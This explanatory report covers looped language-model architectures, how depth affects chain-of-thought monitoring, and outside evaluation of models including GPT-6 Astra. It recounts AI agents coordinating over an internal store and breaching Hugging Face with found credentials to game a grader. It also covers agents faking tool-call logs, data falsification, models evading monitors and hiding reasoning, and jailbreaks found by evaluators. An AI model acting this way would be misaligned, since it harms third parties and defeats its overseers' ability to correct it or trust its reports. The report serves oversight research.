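The best-known published example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues described in 2025. The Information reportedly compared OpenAI's approach to theirs. Huginn has an entry block, a core block that it applies r times, and an exit block:

e = entry(x)

sᵢ = core(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = exit(sᵣ)

- x is the text so far, and e is the entry block's representation of it.
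- sᵢ is the internal state after i passes through the core, and s₀ is the starting state.
- p is the set of probabilities for the next token.

The core uses the same weights on every pass, but its input changes because it includes the core's previous output. The input also includes e each time, which keeps information about the original text available. After r passes, the exit block turns the final state into probabilities, and the model picks a token as usual.

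If the entry block has a layers, the core c and the exit block b, the number of layers the model applies for each token is

d = a + r × c + b

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times. The order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the model does eight layers' worth of processing but stores weights for only four.

The same count works for published models that Raschka describes:

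| Model | Distinct layers | Passes | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2, through all layers | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4, through all layers | 192 |
| Huginn, shorter setting | 8 | 32, through the middle four | 132 |
| Huginn, longer setting | 8 | 64, through the middle four | 260 |

Huginn's developers varied the number of passes at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. Its accuracy on a test of everyday sentence completion levelled off after about eight passes, while its maths and programming scores improved with further passes.

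Looped models can still write reasoning traces, because a loop adds calculations before each token, as extra layers would. Other designs would remove text from the reasoning altogether by feeding the model's final internal state back in as its next input. Nobody has reported that Astra does this.

### What a developer gains from looping

Reusing layers saves memory because the developer stores fewer weights, but it saves much less computation. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 44 different layers once, and needs just as much working memory for earlier tokens. In experiments that Raschka cites, reusing layers left the amount of memorised information nearly unchanged but improved performance on multi-step maths problems.

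Estimates of how much computing power looping saves differ widely. Kahn writes that studies have found looped models matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. SMELT, a September 2026 paper that Raschka discusses, estimates that looping takes 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach a given accuracy in predicting text. SMELT's comparison is more informative for a large developer because it holds compute per token, total parameters and working memory roughly equal. A reduction that size is useful but probably doesn't account for most of Astra's improvement, which Raschka attributes mainly to better training data and methods.

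### Why the depth between written tokens matters

An ordinary model has to write out part of any long chain of reasoning. At each token, a layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. Information therefore moves up one layer with every step and reaches the top after as many steps as there are layers. To continue the chain, the model has to write a token and start again from the bottom layer.

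Suppose a model with 120 layers writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning. It applies layers 360,000 times in total, but at most 120 in a row before it must write a token. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 sequential steps, the model has to write down part of it, and a monitor has a chance to catch it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Redwood Research proposed a version that counts individual operations on pairs of numbers, because developers define a "layer" in different ways. For a standard model, it is approximately

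depth = L × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, h is the width of the model's internal state, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add many numbers in pairs, so 16,384 numbers take 14 rounds of addition.

A hypothetical model with 120 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 120 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 10,800. Running the whole stack twice would double that to 21,600, more than any open-source reasoning model has reached. Redwood puts the current maximum at 17,000.

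These numbers are tiny compared with those of a model that reasons for 1,000 steps in its internal state without writing anything, which would be 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. If Pachocki is right, Astra is far less deep than such a model.

A shallow model can still write misleading or garbled reasoning traces, because depth limits only how much sequential work the model can do between tokens.

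### Is a modest loop worse than extra layers?

Pachocki's statement implies that Astra's loop, if it has one, is no more worrying than an ordinary model of the same depth. Astral Codex Ten explains the reasoning with hypothetical layer counts of 120 for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. Developers have added layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and no one objected that this would make monitoring impossible. If a model with 180 distinct layers would have been acceptable, one that reaches 180 by repeating layers should be too.

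This argument is convincing for models of equal depth. *How concerned should we be* suggests that a 32-layer model that loops twice may even be slightly easier to monitor than a 64-layer model, because reusing weights limits what the second pass can do.

Comparing Astra with GPT-4 may understate the recent increase in depth, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and OpenAI's later models may have been shallower. This is plausible because Erdil estimates that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and smaller models tend to have fewer layers. Redwood therefore thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. The depth of open-source models has hardly grown in recent years, and Redwood considers even a doubling of depth equivalent to years of ordinary scaling.

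Two rough estimates suggest different effects from doubling a model's layers. Experiments with open-weight models suggest that a model needs 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without written reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. But the researchers are not very confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones. Joey Yudelson estimates from related data that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a test called SHADE-Arena. If so, Astra's extra depth would make it only a little better at evading them.

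The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that such limits offer much protection. Experts in circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of a given depth can compute, have told him that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. He thinks a model that writes a token after every few hundred layers would have only a "fake bound". His objection also applies to large ordinary models, so it weakens OpenAI's reassurance but is not evidence that the loop is the problem.

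### The fear that OpenAI will turn up the loop

Tech Brew quotes Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, as calling the change potentially "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worries mainly about later models. Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops and OpenAI had set it low for now. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, also warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the repetition and make the reasoning impossible to monitor, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*.

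The equivalence with ordinary layers fails when a developer wants to make a model deeper. An ordinary model needs new layers, which are expensive to train, whereas a developer can train a model like Huginn mostly at a low depth setting and raise it afterwards. Under pressure from a rival, a developer could decide to do this in hours instead of months.

Published results suggest that developers may not be able to raise the number of loops very far. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two because further loops brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. *How concerned should we be* cites a 2026 experiment in which ordinary looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, though a stabilised version trained with up to 12. The essay lists Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops, as the largest published looped model. An AI model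 wrote the essay's summary of this literature, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers. The papers all describe models much smaller than Astra, so they can't show what OpenAI could achieve with far more computing power.

OpenAI could answer Greenblatt without publishing the design. It would need to say whether Astra performs better with more loops, and whether it would after a little extra training. If neither were true, Astra would be much closer to an ordinary deep model.

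### Was readable reasoning too fragile to rely on anyway?

Pachocki also said that monitoring reasoning traces was fragile and becoming harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He had taken a similar position in July 2025, when he was one of around 40 people who wrote a paper describing readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The paper, which also had authors from Redwood, recommended that developers consider monitorability alongside ability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

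Pachocki's argument that traces are fragile supports developing other safeguards, but it is a poor reason to make traces less informative before those safeguards exist. Making them somewhat less informative would matter little if they were always going to become unreliable, but their fragility is also a reason to take more care, and they have already been useful. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that reading them was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the attack on Hugging Face. Pachocki himself calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of OpenAI's research.

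### What tests of Astra can show

Greenblatt said Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", which fits OpenAI's finding about tasks done without written reasoning. But an outside tester must check that the model is not writing a hidden trace, which Astra sometimes did in Zhang's tests even at its lowest setting.

A more direct test of depth would use problems whose steps have to happen in order. For example, a tester could give the model a long list in which entry 7 points to entry 31, entry 31 points to entry 4, and so on, and ask which entry it reaches after a certain number of jumps. If the model answers without writing out intermediate steps, the number of jumps at which it starts to fail roughly indicates how many steps it can do internally. But a model with 240 distinct layers and one that runs 120 layers twice might fail at about the same point.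 Training also affects the result, because a model may learn shortcuts that cover several jumps at once.

Looping adds steps but not storage, so reasoning that is unusually strong relative to factual knowledge could be a sign of it. But even this would be weak evidence, because a model trained heavily on maths would show the same gap.

Astra's shorter traces are not decisive evidence of hidden reasoning either, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so uses fewer tokens. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to perform about as well, and Raschka says nobody seriously concludes from this that Sol's reasoning is hidden.

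Repeated layers should also slow a model down, especially on long prompts. If Astra ran twice as many attention layers as GPT-5.6 Sol on the same chips, all else equal, the part of the delay that grows with the square of the prompt's length should roughly double. From its timings, Epoch's best estimate of that part was only about 12% higher for Astra than for Sol, and even the upper end of Astra's interval was well short of double. This is some evidence against Astra being twice as deep as Sol, but OpenAI may have run Astra on more or faster chips. In any case, adding distinct layers would slow a model about as much as repeating them.

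The price of running Astra is even less informative about its design, because it also depends on OpenAI's profit margin and on how many tokens Astra writes. Tom's Hardware reported that Astra cost 50% more than Sol to run on the same set of tests, but less than Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

### Why each developer may adopt the technique

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also discussing recurrent depth, according to a report by The Information that Mynet cited via TechCrunch. Discussing the technique doesn't mean they used it, but the claim helps explain why critics looked beyond Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

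A simple game with two developers, A and B, shows how this could happen even if both value readable reasoning. The numbers are illustrative. Each developer starts with a payoff of 3. If only one adopts the technique, it takes business worth 2 from the other. Each adoption also lowers both developers' payoffs by 1, because losing oversight makes accidents more likely and an accident at one company would hurt the whole industry. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

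| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by refraining. If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by refraining. Whatever B does, A does better by adopting, and the same is true for B. So both adopt and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had refrained.

More generally, let g be the business a lone adopter gains and c the loss each adoption causes each developer. Adopting changes a developer's own payoff by g − c, whether or not the other adopts, but if both adopt, each is 2c worse off than if neither had. The trap therefore exists whenever g > c > 0.

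If SMELT's estimate is right, g may be small, at least for modest loops. But even a small advantage can be valuable when developers overtake each other so often. Kahn also notes that hiding part of the reasoning makes a model harder to distil, which gives developers another reason to adopt the technique. Even so, c may exceed g, in which case a well-informed developer would refrain on its own. The danger is that developers can measure g in lower bills and better scores but may not notice c until something goes wrong.

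### What verified disclosure would change

Disclosure doesn't change the payoffs in a single round. It can help because developers release models repeatedly and can respond to each other. Suppose each promises to refrain for as long as the other does. If A secretly adopts the technique and B finds out after k releases, A gets 4 for each of those releases and 1 for every release after that. Let δ be the weight A gives to each release relative to the one before. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if

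3 ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/3

With δ = 0.8, A does better by keeping the promise if B would discover cheating within four releases, but slightly better by cheating if discovery takes five. Outside tests cannot easily detect a loop, so B might not find out for a long time without reliable information from A. A check at every release would reduce k to 1 and make cheating clearly worse for A than keeping the promise.

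Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes how such checks could work. Developers would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and outside evaluators would verify the figures without having to see the architecture. The evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them. Each developer would publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability.

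Interviews give weaker assurance than inspecting the design, but several employees would have to lie or stay silent for the report to give a false figure. To address the concern that depth can be adjusted, the report would have to include both the current setting and the greatest depth at which the model works well. Redwood also considers this maximum useful to know.

Publishing depth figures could also encourage imitation. If the leading model were three times as deep as its rivals, other developers would learn that extra depth might be worth trying, much as they learned from o1 that long reasoning worked. Reputational pressure alone may not be enough, because a developer may accept the criticism and carry on. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor. Verification would make a promise to refrain credible, but developers are not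 obliged to make that promise.

Redwood suggests that developers express a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki's statement that Astra is "within a factor of two" of GPT-4 already gives a multiple, but GPT-4's depth is secret. OpenAI could make the statement far more useful by comparing Astra with an open-weight model instead and letting an outsider check the result.

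## Can safety be assessed when the reasoning is hidden?

Safety can be assessed only partly when the reasoning is hidden. An outsider who sees a model's answers and actions can establish that it did something dangerous in a test, but will find it much harder to establish why a model behaved well. The model may have respected its limits, recognised the test or passed by luck. Running more trials can address luck, but an assessor usually needs the reasoning trace to tell whether the model respected its limits or recognised the test.

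### Why a good result needs explaining

OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target appears to come from the honeypot test described in the model's system card. The model gets a difficult hacking task with an authorised target, while a second system nearby has a security flaw and contains the answer. A model passes if it leaves the second system alone, but a model that suspects a trap will also do this, so its actions alone can't distinguish the two cases.

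OpenAI used another model to search the traces for reasoning about grading or monitoring. Astra's reasoning of this kind was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which strayed in 48% of cases, also reasoned about how OpenAI had constructed the honeypot. If Astra's traces are complete, this makes it less likely that Astra passed by spotting the trap, something the two scores alone could not have shown.

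Astra did leave its authorised scope in a different test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. In a subset of runs likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the scope in every trace, so it cannot have acted out of ignorance of the limits. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

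Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's reasoning traces but not Sol's. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra's traces showed that it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It could not check whether Sol suspected a test as often, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead, which suspected a test in 27.7% of samples at xhigh.

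OpenAI could go further because it had both sets of traces. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, and a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's traces showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's trace showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it misses any awareness that did not appear in the traces.

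### How the agents got into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, to prove it succeeded. According to OpenAI's incident report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI ran the test with GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, without the safeguards it applies to customers' requests.

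OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they could all install software from an internal store called Artifactory. In May, agents in training runs started leaving each other notes there. In the first, an agent asked for a missing file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 8 July, agents in the ExploitGym test began using Artifactory folder names to write messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

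METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Some agents took charge and assigned work to others. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day it uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to exploit the flaw, and about 700 took part in the attack.

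The agents ran code on 41 of the site's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

### What the traces showed about motive

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt by the agents to steal answers, which is the obvious explanation because Hugging Face hosts test datasets. METR came to a different conclusion. Its team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces.

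Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so submitting the flags would have worked.

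The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Better protection for the answers would help prevent theft but would do little to stop agents that already have the answers from trying to fool the grader.

The traces also showed that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and they were inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly took part.

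At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Some succeeded on a small scale, and METR found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not look at it. The reasoning in those transcripts was therefore a more reliable record than the log of actions.

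OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it.

METR's reading has limits too. Its staff could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models that they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search for faked tool calls, and it missed some made by the agent that had started the message board. METR also could not rerun the research model to test whether information about how the scorer worked would have changed its behavior.

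OpenAI used traces to look for the causes of the incident in training. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library found a way to reach the original and copied it. The training program rewarded the result. OpenAI found that cheating of this kind increased during the training runs that led to the incident. Testing the finished model would not have revealed that history.

### Would monitoring have stopped the attack?

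OpenAI says that its current trace monitoring "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It wasn't monitoring these tests at the time because it had focused on its staff's use of coding agents. The claim is plausible, since OpenAI found that the models were very explicit in their traces about trying to deceive the grader. But OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover whether the safeguards work.

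An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, which OpenAI's staff traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

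Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that trace monitoring offers little practical protection, because a monitor that can spot harm in one trace may still fail to raise useful alarms across millions. The arithmetic supports his concern. If a monitor reads a million runs, ten of them dangerous, and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, about 99% of its alarms will be false even if it catches all ten, and tired staff may start to dismiss them.

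OpenAI has tried to deal with this by now expecting staff to pause an activity if they can't determine within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. The July attack should have been fairly easy to catch, because a monitor needed to recognise only one of the hundreds of agents involved. A single agent that wrote little about its plans would be much harder to catch.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

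Davies and Bearman treat trace monitoring as a chain of five conditions. If one fails, the later ones no longer matter. They propose an indicator for each condition and check what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three companies got the same marks.

| Condition | Proposed indicator | Disclosure by each company |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access to raw traces and relevant architecture details for qualified outsiders | Partial |
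| People can read it | Average legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It is faithful | Results of several tests, covering the different ways a trace can mislead | Partial |
| A monitor can use it to catch harm | Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | Partial |
| It adds to what actions alone reveal | Difference in performance between monitors with and without the trace | Full |

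Davies and Bearman say that at least one company has reported every indicator, which they take as evidence that reporting them all is feasible. Their claim about what has been reported is true only if partial reports count, because no company publishes the full set of faithfulness tests. The marks also don't show some differences. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind reports legibility in the form Davies and Bearman propose.

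The audit measures disclosure, not safety. A company could get full marks for publishing results that showed its monitoring had failed.

### How faithful are the traces?

Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a reasoning trace can mislead its reader. A model may produce an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation from writing, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice and order of words, a practice called steganography.

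A tester can look for invented justifications by adding a cue to the question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model then chooses C more often but never mentions the professor, its reasoning traces have left out something that changed its answers. The tester can check whether the model relies on its trace by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer gets worse. Rewording the trace while keeping its meaning can expose a code hidden in the wording.

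OpenAI found invented or incomplete justifications in Astra. In a test called "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", a change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. Anthropic's recent system cards also consistently report some unfaithful reasoning, although Davies and Bearman note that its more powerful models do better.

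Critics have argued for years that a model's written reasoning should not be taken as an account of how the model works, as Barez and colleagues do in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues accept in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning can be unfaithful on simple problems, but argue that a model often has to write out its reasoning to solve a complex one.

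Both can be right, because a monitor doesn't need a complete explanation. If an agent writes that it plans to fake a log, that sentence is a good reason to stop it even if the rest of the trace is misleading. A trace that looks innocent is much weaker evidence, since the model may have left out the important part.

Korbak and colleagues' argument gets weaker as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can do without a reasoning trace may have increased about tenfold. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that leading models can do consequential computation that leaves no readable mark in their output, though they showed this only on synthetic tasks.

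Training can also make a trace less faithful to the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that a monitor with access to traces could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs. But in its account of the same work, OpenAI warned that penalising "bad thoughts" during training may not stop bad behaviour. A model can learn to cheat without writing about it, so an outsider who finds a clean trace also needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the content of traces during training.

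### What the developers measured

OpenAI tests monitorability by having a second model answer a question about what the first one did, such as whether it cheated. It combines two rates into a score:

score = (share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

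OpenAI ran the test with monitors that saw only the trace, only the actions, or everything. The monitor that saw only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence. The monitor that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while the one that saw everything generally did worse.

The improvement on actions is less encouraging than it sounds. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures when told to. Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics, while Astra usually put the figures in comments that were obviously encoded. OpenAI says Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done, not because it intended to hide it any less.

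Developers also test how well a model can control what it writes in its trace, since a model with more control may be better at misleading a monitor. OpenAI gives the model a question and an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace and still answered correctly.

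The table shows what each developer reported about this kind of control. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from Davies and Bearman.

| Model | Control over its trace | Earlier model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9%, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.1%; GPT-5.5 Thinking, 1.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | "slightly increased", with the best-performing prompt | Claude Mythos Preview |
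| Gemini 4 Argon | No higher, after allowing for length | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

These results cannot show which company's model has the most control. Each developer compared its model with one of its own earlier models, so Google's model, whose control was "no higher", could have more control than Anthropic's, whose control was "slightly increased".

An instruction is also harder to follow throughout a long trace. If a model had a 99% chance of obeying it in each sentence, it would get through ten sentences without a mistake 90% of the time, but through a hundred only 37% of the time. OpenAI therefore compared traces of similar length.

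Google DeepMind says that monitoring Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", but that its traces remain legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore all report some decline or difficulty, and none had an obvious commercial reason to invent it. The companies use different tasks, definitions and monitors, so it is impossible to compare how much worse monitoring has become at each. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for these tests, and a stronger or weaker monitor would have given different scores.

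Outsiders also can't repeat most of the tests, because the tests are largely private and running them requires the raw traces.

OpenAI also told Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of its own systems without being noticed. A monitor designed for the test had access to the whole record and flagged anything suspicious. It caught nearly every attempt. In one attempt it missed, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented this as a permitted test. The system OpenAI uses in practice has to be more selective about alerting the security team, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering an alert.

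OpenAI says it will not accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said where the limit is. In its safety overview, it also says that Astra's results make it important to develop ways to audit models without relying on traces.

### What different outsiders can check

The table compares three outsiders who run the same test. The first sees only the model's answers and actions, the second also gets summaries of its reasoning, and the third gets the raw traces.

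| Safety claim | Answers and actions only | With summaries | With raw traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did something forbidden in this test | Yes, if the log is genuine | Yes, if the log is genuine | Yes, and faked entries are easier to spot |
| It behaved well without recognising the test | No | No, but a summary may reveal that it did recognise it | Partly |
| It broke a rule for a particular reason | Mostly guesswork | A possible lead | Good evidence, but not proof |
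| Its reasoning is readable | No | No | Yes |
| Its reasoning is faithful | No | No | Partly |
| A monitor that reads traces would catch harm | No | No | For the kinds of harm tested |
| It did no important reasoning outside its trace | No | No | No |

Outsiders can check many claims about a model's abilities and refusals from its answers and actions alone. If a model writes working attack code when asked, that is enough to show it can, even if its reasoning trace is hidden. Outsiders can also test the explanations a model gives in its answers. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 leading models this way and concluded that the explanations help predict what a model will do, but this finding does not show whether a hidden trace is faithful.

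A summary is more useful for raising concerns than for settling them. If it includes the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the assessor has a reason to distrust the result. If it doesn't, the model may have had no such suspicion, or the summariser may have left it out. A good summary of METR's transcripts might have included the agents' fear of the scorer, but METR would have had to trust OpenAI's summariser to keep the detail that contradicted OpenAI's account.

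Raw traces let an assessor look for such details directly, but reading them is not always enough. To test faithfulness, the assessor must also be able to run the model on altered questions and sometimes altered traces. To judge whether monitoring works in practice, the assessor needs the developer's real monitor and a record of how staff responded to its alerts. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff already knew that agents were using a message board, and they let the test continue.

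## What access do outside evaluators get, and on whose terms?

Outside evaluators get whatever access a developer agrees to give them. During 2026, some went from having a few days with an unreleased model to spending months inside a company with access to its data and staff. But developers still choose the evaluators and can usually remove confidential material from what the evaluators publish.

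### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | What an evaluator can do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests, as any customer can | Can a user get harmful help despite the safeguards? |
| Interface without safeguards | Send the same requests with filters and refusals reduced | How dangerous would the model be if its safeguards failed? |
| Raw traces | Read the model's complete written reasoning | Did it suspect a test, and why did it act as it did? |
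| Weights and activations | Retrain the model, or examine the numbers it computes as it works | Does it have abilities or do reasoning that its text doesn't show? |
| Training records and staff | Follow a behaviour back through training and ask how people handled alerts | Where did the behaviour come from, and would the company catch it? |

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat the safeguards, and can retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Documents about how the developer built and tested the model help the auditor decide where to look.

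Evaluators who get one kind of access may still lack simpler kinds. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had raw traces but could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

### A few days before release

Much outside testing happens shortly before a release and through an interface. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR got the final model, a "railfree" version, raw traces and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

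Outside evaluators can also have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to examine GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work, so it may have missed dangers it had no time to look for. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

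Government institutes can work with developers for longer. The UK's AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and worked with the company weekly, using tools that were not public, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI found universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in every system it tested. It also found that safeguards had improved and that differences between systems mostly reflected how much effort each company had made, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports. AISI doesn't need a developer's money, but it works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement.

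The number of outside testers a company works with is a poor measure of how much those testers can see. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Four developers and one report

Pre-release tests focus on a single model, but some risks depend on how a company uses and monitors its models. METR tried to assess these risks in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, and described how they used and monitored AI internally.

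METR concluded that a company's own agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement, but the Sol evaluation a month later again required company approval. In the pilot, the companies could redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of their information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. If companies leave when their private results look bad, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

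METR acknowledged that, to maintain good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims that the evidence doesn't support is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend, because a regulator or customer would want to know which company had the weakest controls.

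### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation examined a single company in more depth. On 29 July, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI asked for one of these, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how that behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, and what the agents did to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

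OpenAI planned for a two-day visit by METR. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show what share of the agents joined the attack, because it will tend to omit those that did not. In its drafts, METR pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by whether the agent had used the message board. Without these transcripts, METR's finding that over 90% of the established agents on the board joined the attack would have been much weaker.

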